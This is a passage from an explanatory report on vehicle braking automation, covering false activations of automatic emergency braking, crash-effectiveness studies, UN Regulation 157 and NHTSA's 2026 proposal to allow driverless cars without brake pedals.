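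The 2026 update also weakens the explanation that the complaints came only from owners' misunderstanding. If Honda can reduce the complaints by changing when and how hard the car brakes, at least some of them were about the software. The second bulletin doesn't show how many of those concerned AEB and how many concerned cruise control.

### What complaint counts leave out

Most drivers who experience unwanted braking probably never tell NHTSA. Tesla had about 22 times as many reports as the agency did, and Honda had about four times as many for the Insight and Passport. The difference between these ratios may partly reflect how easily owners can contact each company, so the ratios don't measure how often the cars brake unexpectedly.

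The Insight and Passport figures allow a rough estimate of how many cars were affected, including those never reported. NHTSA's 106 complaints and Honda's 412 reports add up to 518, but they involved only 475 different vehicles. Assuming the other 43 came from owners who told both, about 41 percent of the people who complained to NHTSA (43 of the 106) also told Honda. If the same share of all affected owners told Honda, its 412 reports imply about 1,000 affected cars, or one in 290.

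The true number is probably higher, because 41 percent overstates the share of affected owners who told Honda. Owners angry enough to complain to a government agency are more likely than others to have also complained to the manufacturer.

Crashes caused by unwanted braking can also go unrecognized. If AEB stops a car suddenly and another car hits it from behind, the police and insurers will usually blame the second driver for following too closely, and they may never ask why the first car stopped.

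Publicity, by contrast, increases the number of complaints. Claims Journal reported 46 complaints about the Insight and Passport when NHTSA opened that case. Ten months later there were 106, although the cars had been on the road for years and the agency had added only one model year. The number of alleged crashes was still three. Perhaps drivers with serious crashes had already complained, and news of the investigation prompted others to report milder events. NHTSA also found that complaints about Teslas rose around the time of the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage.

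A few cars can account for many reports. The owner of the 2020 Accord described the interstate incident as the fifth in just over two weeks. A complaint filed the same day, *NHTSA ODI #11687760* (vindecoder.site, 2025), appears to concern the same car and describes a seventh incident, in which it slowed from 70 to 60 mph. NHTSA's Tesla document lists 25,900 reports and 3,547 distinct vehicles. If those vehicles account for all the reports, the average is about seven reports per vehicle.

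Repeated reports about the same car inflate the count of affected cars, but they can help explain the problem. If an older car suddenly starts braking often for no reason, that suggests a damaged or misaligned sensor, while unwanted braking by many cars at the same spot suggests a software problem.

Calculating a rate from a count of reports requires the distance traveled. If the 695,000 Teslas each covered 20,000 kilometers a year for four years, the 25,900 reports would amount to one for every 2.1 million kilometers. But the problem occurred only with cruise control on. If drivers used it for a tenth of that distance, the rate would be one report for every 215,000 kilometers of cruise control use. NHTSA asked Honda for the mileage of each car at the time of its incident, but a rate also requires the mileage of the cars that had no incident.

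Complaints per car are a poor guide to danger even when the number of cars is known. In the Tesla case, NHTSA received about 1.7 complaints for every 1,000 vehicles, roughly four times the rate for the Honda Accord and CR-V. But 2.4 percent of the Honda complaints involved an alleged crash, while none of the Tesla complaints did. At the Honda rate, about 28 of the Tesla complaints would have involved one.

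Unwanted braking is difficult to reproduce because it may depend on the angle of the sun, a vehicle in the next lane and the car's exact position on a bend. A mechanic who notices nothing unusual on a short test drive has therefore learned very little. If a fault occurs on average once every 5,000 kilometers, a 50-kilometer test drive has only a 1 percent chance of catching it.

The stored braking events that NHTSA requested from Honda are more useful than a test drive. Investigators can use them to confirm that the car braked and to tell whether AEB, cruise control or the driver applied the brakes. But none of the details the agency requested would show whether anything was in the road. To determine that, investigators need camera images or sensor data saved when the system triggered the braking.

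## Crashes prevented compared with crashes caused

Complaints and recalls show only the harm from automatic emergency braking (AEB). To estimate the benefit, researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without it. The best American studies find that AEB roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. Known crashes from false activation are far fewer than the crashes prevented, but the difference is smaller for injuries, and the averages don't show who gets hurt.

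### How the largest studies measured the benefit

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from NHTSA and competing carmakers. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, runs the partnership and analyzes the data. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), MITRE matched nine manufacturers' records of the safety features on 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes.

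Counting crashes per car could mislead, because people may drive newer, better-equipped cars more, or in different places. PARTS therefore compared rear-end crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should help prevent, with those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. AEB should barely affect the second kind, so those crashes indicate how much time the cars spend in traffic.

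PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) is a smaller study of small SUVs and pickups. Its counts show how the method works.

| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| First count divided by the second | 0.235 | 0.496 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |

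The ratio is 53 percent lower for cars with AEB, or 48 percent lower after PARTS adjusted for differences such as model year and state.

The main study, with far more vehicles, found a 49 percent reduction, which grew from 46 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent in 2021 to 2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that AEB prevented 55 percent of rear-end crashes with a moderate or worse injury. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the figure is nearly 60 percent for newer models.

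The overall result has changed little in a decade. In an updated analysis described in IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 50 percent. Modern systems handle harder tests, though. IIHS introduced a tougher, higher-speed test in 2024, and only three of the first ten small SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

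### Where AEB helps less

The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller. PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and scooter riders, by 9 percent. In its later injury study, PARTS estimated a 10 percent reduction in fatal and serious crashes, but there were too few of these crashes to rule out the possibility that the system had no effect. IIHS estimated in 2022 that pedestrian AEB prevented 25 to 27 percent of pedestrian crashes.

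AEB also helps older drivers less. It reduced rear-end crashes by 52 percent for drivers under 25 but only 35 percent for those aged 75 or over, according to PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). One possible reason, which PARTS calls speculative, is that people cut in front of older drivers more often.

The 2026 study also found more AEB-equipped cars than expected in rear-end crashes on bends and winter roads. A crude estimate from its counts is that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 58 percent on straight roads and 43 percent on bends. By road surface, the estimated reduction is 58 percent on dry roads, but only about 25 percent on snow or slush and 22 percent on ice. These estimates are not adjusted for the age of the car or other differences.

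These crude figures probably overstate the benefit in every condition, since the adjusted average is 49 percent. The differences between conditions are more informative. AEB seems to prevent fewer crashes on bends, where it also predicts the car's path least reliably.

### Whether other cars hit them from behind more often

False activations could distort the results of the PARTS method as well as cause crashes. If cars with AEB often braked for no reason, other drivers would hit them from behind more often. Under that method, those crashes would count as evidence that the cars spent more time in traffic, which would make AEB look more effective than it is.

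PARTS used mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles to compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). Per mile, cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50 percent less often and were hit from behind 6 percent less often. The margin of error for the second figure runs from 1 to 10 percent less often, but a more cautious calculation, which treated each vehicle separately, widened it to between 14 percent less often and 3 percent more often.

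So there is no sign that AEB increases these crashes, though the data can't exclude a small increase. The apparent decrease may come from differences between drivers, since PARTS had no information on their age or sex. Or collision warnings may help drivers brake earlier and more gently, which gives the traffic behind more time to react.

A real benefit of that kind could hide some harm, because the study measures only the net change. If gentler braking prevented 100 crashes from behind and false activations caused 40, the data would show 60 fewer crashes. The PARTS studies also define a rear-end crash as involving exactly two vehicles, so that category leaves out a pile-up that starts with a needless stop.

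### NHTSA's estimate for FMVSS 127

In the 2024 rule, NHTSA estimated that FMVSS 127 would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It put the net benefit to society at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion. The agency adjusted past crash figures for safety rules that had recently taken effect, to avoid crediting AEB with their effects.

The estimate holds only if cars that pass the track tests also prevent crashes on real roads. The yearly saving would not reach that size until compliant cars had largely replaced older ones, since the standard applies only to new vehicles.

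Pedestrian protection accounts for about 40 percent of the rule's expected benefit. NHTSA compared versions of the rule using "equivalent lives", a measure that combines deaths and injuries. A standard that covered only vehicles ahead would save 314 to 388 equivalent lives a year, while the version NHTSA chose would save 517 to 638. Requiring pedestrian protection to work in the dark accounts for about a quarter of the total benefit, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

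The pedestrian part of NHTSA's estimate has the least support from past crashes. If new systems prevented only 9 percent of pedestrian crashes, as PARTS found for cars built up to 2023, the rule would probably save fewer lives than NHTSA expects. The agency could reply that the rule requires much better performance than those cars offered, especially at night.

The size of any deduction for false activations is also uncertain, because NHTSA is still asking for data on them.

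### A rough balance for rear-end crashes

If each car travels 20,000 kilometers (12,400 miles) a year, a million cars cover 12.4 billion miles. At the PARTS rate in the table, a million cars with AEB would hit the vehicle ahead about 1,100 times a year. Since AEB halves these crashes, it prevents about as many as still happen, or another 1,100 a year.

The crashes caused are harder to count. NHTSA's investigation of the Honda Accord and CR-V has the most alleged crashes, with 47 among nearly 3 million vehicles, or about 16 per million. If the vehicles had been on the road for an average of four years when NHTSA counted, the rate is about four per million a year.

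| Per million cars per year | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by AEB | 1,100 | 140 |
| Alleged in the Honda investigation | 4 | 8 |
| Actual cases per reported case needed to cancel the benefit | 275 | 18 |

Crashes caused would equal crashes prevented only if 275 had occurred for every one in the Honda files. Even if all 47 crashes in the files had happened in a single year, there would have to be about 70 for every one recorded.

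The margin for injuries is much smaller. According to NHTSA, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles caused 142,611 injuries a year between 2016 and 2019, or about one for every eight crashes. At that rate, preventing 1,100 crashes prevents about 140 injuries. The Honda files contain 93 incidents with an alleged injury, or eight per million cars a year. Eighteen actual cases for every reported one would cancel the benefit.

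Under-reporting on that scale is conceivable, particularly for minor injuries. But the two kinds of injury are probably not equally severe. Roughly half or more of the Honda injury incidents involved no reported collision, so many of the injuries may have been bruises or sore necks. AEB also prevents a larger share of crashes with moderate or worse injuries than of rear-end crashes in general, so 140 may be too low.

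The PARTS data on cars hit from behind provide a check that doesn't rely on complaints. Other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind about 4,800 times a year per million cars. If AEB had raised that number by 3 percent, the upper limit in the cautious calculation, it would have caused about 140 of those crashes. That would be 35 times the rate in the Honda files, but an eighth of the number prevented. AEB would have to make crashes from behind about 30 percent more common to cancel the benefit, and the data clearly rule out an increase that large for the vehicles studied.

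#### Why the figures are not strictly comparable

The benefit figures come from police reports and the harm figures from owners' allegations, some of which may describe cruise control or justified braking. The figures also cover different vehicles. NHTSA investigated these Hondas because owners complained about them, so they probably brake needlessly more often than the average car. The PARTS figures are averages for small SUVs and pickups from nine manufacturers.

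PARTS publishes only results that combine several manufacturers. A model with unusually frequent false activations would hardly affect the average, and its owners might benefit much less than average. The calculation is therefore evidence for AEB as a technology, but it can't be used to establish that any particular car is safe.

### What a favorable average leaves out

#### Who gets hurt

AEB mainly protects the people in the car that has it and in the vehicle ahead. A false activation endangers some of the same people, as well as those behind, who had no say in whether that car had AEB. A motorcyclist following a car that suddenly stops is especially vulnerable.

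AEB in the following vehicle reduces this danger. Red-light cameras prevent dangerous side-on crashes at junctions but lead to more rear-end crashes because some drivers stop suddenly. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) describes a study showing that the spread of AEB will reduce this side effect. The same should apply when a false activation stops the car ahead. If AEB halves the chance of hitting a braking car and 90 percent of following vehicles have it, sudden stops would cause 45 percent fewer crashes.

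The remaining harm would fall mostly on people in or near vehicles without AEB. Those vehicles tend to be older, and for years they included many pickups. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* (2022) found that pickups were less likely to have AEB than cars or SUVs. PARTS found that AEB's benefit falls by about 4 percent for every extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) the rear vehicle weighs.

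#### Whether fewer false activations were possible

A system can prevent far more crashes than it causes and still be worse than an available alternative. Suppose one version of AEB prevents 1,000 crashes and causes 10, while a more sensitive version prevents 1,010 and causes 40. The more sensitive version prevents about 25 crashes for every one it causes, but it is worse than the first version because it prevents only 10 more crashes and causes 30 more.

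No published study makes this comparison for real cars, because it requires the false-activation rate of each software version. PARTS shows that the benefit grew in newer models, but not whether false activations rose or fell. Honda's 2026 software update could provide a test. If updated cars have fewer false activations and still avoid as many crashes, some of the harm caused by the earlier software was avoidable.

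Warnings without automatic braking avoid false braking but give up much of the benefit. IIHS found that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27 percent and rear-end crashes with injuries by 20 percent. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the reductions were 50 and 56 percent. Automatic braking therefore accounts for most of the reduction in injury crashes, which is a strong reason to accept some false activations.

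FMVSS 127 should also be judged by comparing two versions of AEB, because nearly all new cars already have the technology. In a fleet of 250 million vehicles, the 24,321 injuries the rule would prevent each year are about 97 per million vehicles. If meeting the standard made cars brake needlessly often enough to cause 97 more injuries per million vehicles a year, the rule would prevent no injuries overall. That is about 12 times the rate alleged in the Honda investigation, so the increase would have to be large.

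#### Whether drivers switch AEB off

False activations could also lead to deaths by persuading drivers to switch AEB off. The PARTS studies don't include a switch-off rate, because manufacturers reported which cars were built with AEB, not whether it was on at the time of a crash. The 49 percent reduction is therefore an average that includes any cars with AEB switched off. If AEB was off in a tenth of them, it would have prevented about 54 percent of rear-end crashes in the rest.

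For every 1 percent of drivers who kept AEB off, about 11 more rear-end crashes would happen per million cars each year, nearly three times the rate of crashes alleged in the Honda investigation. Needless braking could therefore do more harm by annoying drivers into switching AEB off than by causing crashes directly.

PARTS notes that drivers frequently turn off lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. That doesn't show how often they turn off AEB, which intervenes less frequently and, in cars built to the UN rules, turns back on every time the car starts. Connected cars could record how many miles drivers travel with AEB off and whether they turned it off soon after a false activation. PARTS recommends measuring how far people drive with each system available and active.

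### Why the results do not apply to pedal-error systems

Automatic emergency braking usually acts when the driver is doing nothing or braking too weakly, and in most cars the driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator. Its safety record therefore includes the benefit of letting drivers override it. A pedal-error system blocks the accelerator input, so a driver who has good reason to accelerate may have no quick way to override the system.

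Pedal-error crashes are also much rarer than rear-end crashes, so preventing them brings less benefit to offset any harm. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, about 140 times its 2015 estimate of 16,000 pedal-error crashes a year. If a pedal-error system also halved its target crashes, it would prevent roughly eight per million cars each year, compared with 1,100 for AEB. Wrongful refusals that caused four crashes per million, the rate alleged in the Honda investigation, would cancel half of the pedal-error system's benefit.

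The true number of pedal errors is probably higher than official counts, and a wrongful refusal in a parking space rarely causes a crash. Both points favor pedal-error systems. But the example shows that a rate of harm that hardly affects the case for AEB could determine whether a system that prevents far fewer crashes is justified.

The crashes that a pedal-error system might cause would also be harder to find with the PARTS method. A car that loses power while crossing a junction is likely to be hit from the side, and PARTS looked only for cars hit from behind. A fair study would have to include side collisions at junctions and trains hitting cars at railway crossings.

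## Whether a driver's braking may ever be refused

A car that refuses a mistaken accelerator press does what the driver wanted, which was to stop. Refusing the brake would keep the car moving against the driver's wishes. None of the systems described so far does this, but almost every modern car changes the braking that the driver requests with the pedal. Whether a change amounts to a refusal depends on how much stopping power the driver loses and what the driver gains in return.

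### Five ways to change a driver's braking

| | What the car does | Example | Cost in stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amplify** | Brakes harder than the pedal asks | Brake assist | None |
| **Modulate** | Releases and restores the pressure at a wheel, several times a second | Anti-lock brakes | Usually none, but large on gravel |
| **Redistribute** | Changes how much braking each wheel does | Stability control | Usually small |
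| **Delay** | Builds up the pressure later than the driver asks | Some anti-lock brakes, when one side of the road is icy | Moderate |
| **Ignore** | Does not apply the braking | Some automated driving, if braking would cause a collision | The car may not stop |

Brake assist, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in 1996, helps drivers who hit the brake quickly in an emergency but don't press it hard enough. If the pedal goes down fast enough, the system applies full braking until the driver eases off. Many pedal-error detectors also use a fast press as a sign of an emergency. A false alarm matters less with brake assist, because a driver who wanted only light braking can lift off, although the sudden slowing may surprise the driver behind.

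The benefit can be large. A car braking at 8.8 m/s² from 80 km/h (50 mph) stops in 28 meters. If the driver's own effort produces only 5 m/s², the car is still traveling at about 53 km/h (33 mph) after 28 meters.

Anti-lock brakes reduce brake pressure when the driver presses the pedal so hard that a wheel is about to lock. The controller compares the wheel's speed with the car's. If the car is moving at 20 meters per second and the tire's surface at 17, the difference, called slip, is 15 percent of the car's speed. On a paved road, tires grip best at roughly 10 to 20 percent slip. A locked wheel has 100 percent slip, grips less and can't steer the car. The controller therefore lowers the pressure until the wheel speeds up, then raises it again.

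Anti-lock brakes reduce the driver's brake pressure, but usually not the car's stopping power, because the tires could not have used the extra pressure. Loose surfaces are an exception because a locked wheel digs in and piles up material in front of it, which helps stop the car. In track tests in the late 1990s, NHTSA found that anti-lock brakes shortened stops on most surfaces but lengthened them by an average of 27 percent on loose gravel.

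Stability control can brake individual wheels. It estimates the driver's intended path from the steering angle and the car's speed, and a sensor measures how fast the car is rotating. A car following a bend of 100-meter radius at 20 meters per second should turn through about 11 degrees per second. If the sensor measures 20 degrees per second, the rear is sliding outward, and braking the outer front wheel counters the rotation. The system can do this even when the driver isn't braking, and it can also cut engine power.

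Some anti-lock systems are designed to delay part of the driver's braking. When the wheels on one side are on ice and those on the other are on dry asphalt, full braking pulls the car sharply toward the dry side. The controller raises brake pressure more slowly at the front wheel on the dry side, which gives the driver time to steer against the pull. The car takes longer to stop, but it's less likely to spin.

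All these mechanisms help a driver who wants to stop under control. The car still treats the pedal as a request to slow down, but it adjusts the brake pressure for things the driver can't judge or control with one foot, such as the grip at each wheel.

### Field evidence for anti-lock brakes and stability control

Anti-lock brakes did well on test tracks, but the first crash data were disappointing. Farmer, Lund and colleagues found in *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems* (1997) that cars with anti-lock brakes were more likely than expected to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, especially single-vehicle crashes. Farmer's 2001 follow-up found that this excess had largely disappeared in later years.

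In a 2009 study for NHTSA, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all severities by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks and vans. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fatal collisions between cars and pedestrians fell by 13 percent, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 percent.

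Researchers have suggested several reasons for the rise. Drivers used to older brakes may have pumped the pedal, which reduces braking with an anti-lock system, or lifted their foot when they felt it vibrate. Some may have driven faster because they trusted the brakes. Others may have swerved in a panic and, because the front wheels could still steer, gone off the road instead of sliding straight ahead. None of these explanations has firm support. If the last is correct, the system worked as intended, but some drivers could not use the steering control it gave them.

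The results for stability control were much better. NHTSA made it compulsory in 2007, with full effect from model year 2012, and estimated that it reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. Anti-lock brakes had failed to reduce these crashes. Stability control probably did better because it corrects a skid itself, while anti-lock brakes leave the steering to a frightened driver.

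The US brake standard, FMVSS 135, bans manual controls that override anti-lock braking, as Automotive Testing Technology International notes. US rules do allow a switch to turn off stability control, which can hinder a driver who needs to spin the wheels to get out of deep snow. FMVSS 135 also limits wheel lock-up to a tenth of a second at speeds above 15 km/h (9 mph). A driver on gravel may therefore stop later than with locked wheels and has no way to override the system. The ban is still reasonable because most emergency stops happen on paved roads.

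### Brake-throttle override after the Toyota recalls

Brake-throttle override strengthens the driver's braking by reducing engine power when the driver presses both pedals. A simple calculation shows why this matters. An engine of power *P* can accelerate a car of mass *m* at *P*/(*mv*) when the car's speed is *v*, if all the power reaches the wheels. Braking at a rate *b* only just balances the engine at a speed of

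*v* = *P*/(*mb*)

In a 1,600-kilogram car with a 150-kilowatt engine at full power, brakes weakened by heat or lost vacuum to a deceleration of 3 m/s² would balance the engine at about 113 km/h (70 mph). The car would slow to that speed and stay there until the driver shifted to neutral or switched off the engine, or the brakes failed. Air resistance and the gearbox change the exact figure. Brakes in good condition can normally stop a car at full throttle if the driver presses hard and doesn't let up, but not every driver does that at once.

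Some manufacturers, including Chrysler and Nissan, had fitted brake-throttle override years before the Toyota recalls. Toyota began adding it to new models in 2010 and installed it in some recalled cars. NHTSA's 2012 proposal would have required it in light vehicles with electronic throttles and updated an older rule on what the throttle must do when part of the accelerator system fails.

Manufacturers had fitted the override to every new model by the time NHTSA withdrew the proposal, so a mandate would have prevented few additional crashes. But it would have set a common minimum. Without one, each manufacturer decides how soon the engine responds and when to accept both pedals. Because a poor version would not break any standard, NHTSA would have to treat it as a safety defect.

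Because the override needs a signal from the brake pedal, it can help with a pedal error only when the driver's foot presses both pedals.

### UN Regulation 157 and the driver's brake

When an automated system is driving, the person who presses the brake may not have looked at the road for several minutes. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees international vehicle rules, addresses this situation for automated lane keeping. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties.

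The driver's braking has different effects depending on its strength and what else the driver is doing:

- If the driver brakes harder than the system, or uses the brake to hold the car still, this overrides the system's control of speed.
- A press on either pedal that exceeds a "reasonable threshold" makes the system ask the driver to take over. The threshold is there to filter out accidental touches.
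- Braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. Otherwise the car slows down but keeps steering itself.

The regulation sets no pedal force or distance for the threshold, so the manufacturer chooses it and has to satisfy the body that tests the car. A high threshold would protect against a stray foot or a dropped bag, but it could also delay the request to a driver who is pressing lightly because they are unsure what is wrong. Keeping the automated steering on is sensible, because a driver who stamps on the brake with both hands off the wheel cannot steer.

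The same regulation allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's braking, accelerating or steering if it detects an imminent risk of collision "due to this driver input". The system may also use a different override strategy after a severe failure. The car must record when it reduces or suppresses an input, so investigators can later check whether it did.

Suppose the car is traveling at 80 km/h with a truck 20 meters behind at the same speed. The driver wakes from a daydream and brakes at 8 m/s². If the truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the truck hits the car with a speed difference of about 52 km/h (32 mph). If the system limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 8 meters and the truck does not hit the car.

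A driver who brakes hard may have seen a person on the road whom the sensors missed. Braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 82 meters to stop from 80 km/h, compared with 31 meters at 8 m/s². The system can estimate the danger from the truck behind, but not the danger of hitting something it hasn't detected. The driver's braking is evidence that the sensors may have missed something.

This is a real refusal, unlike anti-lock braking, because the tires could have slowed the car more. But the regulation permits it only when the braking itself would cause an imminent collision, and manufacturers don't have to use it. Reducing the braking also leaves the driver some braking, and a system that reduced it only as much as the traffic behind required would do less harm when the driver was right to brake. The regulation doesn't require that restraint and allows full suppression on the same condition.

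The British proposal to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction would also remove a reference to foot controls elsewhere in the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The US proposal to drop the brake pedal

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed allowing some vehicles to have no brake pedal. FMVSS 135, which dates from 1995, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. US safety standards have never required an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026) for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

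The proposal covers only vehicles designed never to have a human driver, with no manual driving controls. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, an automated vehicle that keeps manual controls must still meet all the existing rules. A driverless car with a steering wheel would therefore still need a brake pedal. The proposal also doesn't allow manufacturers to give automation priority over the pedal in cars that people drive.

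In vehicles without controls, onboard systems would have to apply both the main and parking brakes, so a company could not build a car that brakes only on a signal from outside. The braking performance requirements would stay the same. According to *Automotive Testing Technology International*, a car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) must stop within 70 meters with cool brakes, and within 89 meters in at least one of two stops with hot brakes. This means an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s² with cool brakes and 4.3 m/s² with hot ones.

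Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, for a car without a pedal, stopping distance would be measured from when the automated system sends its electronic command, instead of from when a foot presses the pedal. Both methods leave out the time spent deciding to brake, so a car whose software hesitated could still pass the test. At 100 km/h, every tenth of a second of hesitation adds 2.8 meters to the distance the car travels before stopping.

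Manufacturers would also specify which command counts as a full press, because the industry hasn't agreed on a digital equivalent of a panic stop. The proposal doesn't settle whether software may increase brake pressure during the hot tests to compensate for fading brakes.

The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA rejected the argument that only the automated system needs the warning, reasoning that passengers should be able to decide whether to use the vehicle. Another change would no longer require parking brakes to work by friction, even in ordinary cars, but they would still have to hold the car mechanically for five minutes on a 20 percent slope.

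#### Reasons and status

NHTSA gives two main reasons for not requiring a brake pedal in a car that nobody drives. The first is that the pedal is unnecessary and requiring it obstructs new designs. The second is that a passenger might press it, by accident or on purpose, and dangerously interfere with the automated driving. A child or a drunk passenger could plausibly do this, but NHTSA hasn't supported the claim with a count of such incidents. Removing the pedal also removes a way for passengers to stop a car that is about to hit something, so the safety argument depends on whether they would more often cause danger with the pedal or prevent a crash.

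NHTSA (2026) extended the comment deadline from July 27 to August 26. Until a final rule takes effect, manufacturers still need an exemption to sell or commercially operate a car without the required controls (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A US change also would not automatically apply in Canada. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 135, Revision 4* (2025), mandatory since February 2026, is based on the US text from July 2022.

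In July 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from parts of eight standards, including the one for brakes. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, Just Auto reports. NHTSA says Zoox must operate under authorizations that the agency can update as the technology develops.

The agency could compare the car's braking with the standard, but it had no standard for the quality of the car's driving. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the decision, in which NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan.

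The pedal proposal has the same gap. FMVSS 135 tests whether the brakes work when commanded, and for most of its history a human driver gave the command. NHTSA says it is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic and will use its power to investigate defects in the meantime. It usually uses that power after something has gone wrong.

#### Objections

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing and vehicle officials in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes. In its comments, AAMVA (2026) argues that police officers and firefighters have relied on manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies, particularly vehicles that have stopped working. It also asks NHTSA to establish how passenger stop controls will work with the on-board brakes before removing the pedal.

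The first argument supports having some emergency control more than it supports having a pedal. A firefighter can't use a brake pedal to move a stranded robotaxi out of the way, and would have to climb inside a moving one to stop it with the pedal. A standard external control that immobilizes the car, and a way to release the brakes for towing, might help more. The second argument is harder to answer, because NHTSA would be removing a control that everyone understands before deciding what should replace it.

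The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asks NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable standards for automated vehicles first. It cites the agency's July letter to developers, which describes driverless cars that entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. These incidents support the demand for driving standards better than they support keeping the pedal, because a pedal inside an empty car would not have prevented them.

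#### What passengers would keep

NHTSA's proposal leaves open whether passengers would have any way to stop the car. In a footnote quoted in *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash 'Innovation' by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* (Ismail, 2026), the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond. Ismail argues that this would have been a good time to develop an emergency stop procedure. The proposed brake standard would allow a company to provide a button, a touchscreen command or nothing.

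In voluntary industry guidance from 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommended giving passengers in fleet-operated driverless cars some way to interrupt a trip in an emergency. It acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have. According to WardsAuto, the guidance describes two options, and a car may offer one or both. An emergency stop tells the car to come to a controlled halt, after which the fleet may start it again. The other option is an emergency call to the fleet's staff, who can then direct the car.

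A controlled stop gives the passenger much less authority than a brake pedal does. The passenger asks for a stop, and the automated system chooses how hard to brake and perhaps where to stop. This prevents a nervous passenger from halting the car on a railway crossing or in a tunnel. A controlled stop works well for someone who feels ill or notices smoke, because a few more seconds rarely matter.

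A stop request is a poor substitute for a brake pedal when the car has failed to detect something. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 48 meters, while hard braking takes 11 meters. If a passenger requests a stop 20 meters before a child the sensors have missed, a gently braking car will still be traveling at about 38 km/h (24 mph) when it reaches the child.

Few passengers could act that quickly even with a pedal. They aren't expecting to drive, and the seats in a Zoox face inward, so some passengers ride facing backward. The passenger's button could be more useful if the vehicle braked harder when someone pressed it repeatedly or held it down, provided the sensors detected nothing close behind. NHTSA's proposal neither requires nor forbids this.

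## The arguments over which driver inputs should be final

Better sensors alone can't settle when a car may refuse a pedal press. People who debate the question appeal to four ideas: stopping is safer than going, the person responsible must be in command, a mistaken press isn't a real command, and drivers need to know what their car will do. Most of these ideas support stopping a driver who hits the accelerator in front of a shop window. They are harder to apply when a driver has good reason to press just as hard, as in three invented cases:

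- *The railway crossing.* Traffic has left a car standing on the tracks. A gate comes down in front of it, a train is six seconds away, and the driver floors the accelerator.
- *The truck.* A driver joins a highway at 60 km/h (37 mph), sees a truck 40 meters behind doing 90 km/h (56 mph), and floors the accelerator.
- *The attacker.* A man with a hammer stands in front of a stopped car, another car blocks the way back, and the driver floors the accelerator.

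### Stopping is usually safer than going

1. When a car can't tell whether a pedal press is a mistake, it should choose the response that does less harm if it guesses wrong.
2. Stopping when the driver needed to go usually does less harm than going when the driver needed to stop.
3. Therefore the driver's braking should be final, and the car may refuse the accelerator.

A stopped car can't run anyone over, and its driver has time to reconsider. Brake-throttle override follows the same logic by giving the brake priority when the driver presses both pedals.

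The argument's weak point is the word "usually". A stopped car on the railway crossing needs to move about 6 meters to clear the track, which takes two seconds at 3 m/s². If the car blocked the driver's accelerator input outright, it would stay in front of a train it could easily have escaped.

Limiting acceleration can also cause a crash, such as when a faster truck is approaching from 40 meters behind. At full power, the car would match the truck's speed with 28 meters still between them. If software cut the acceleration to a sixth, the truck would hit the car after about six seconds unless its driver braked. Today's pedal-error systems don't work at that speed, but the case matters if regulators extend them to open roads.

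Braking hard just in front of the truck can also be dangerous, so the UN rules on automated lane keeping don't always make the driver's braking final.

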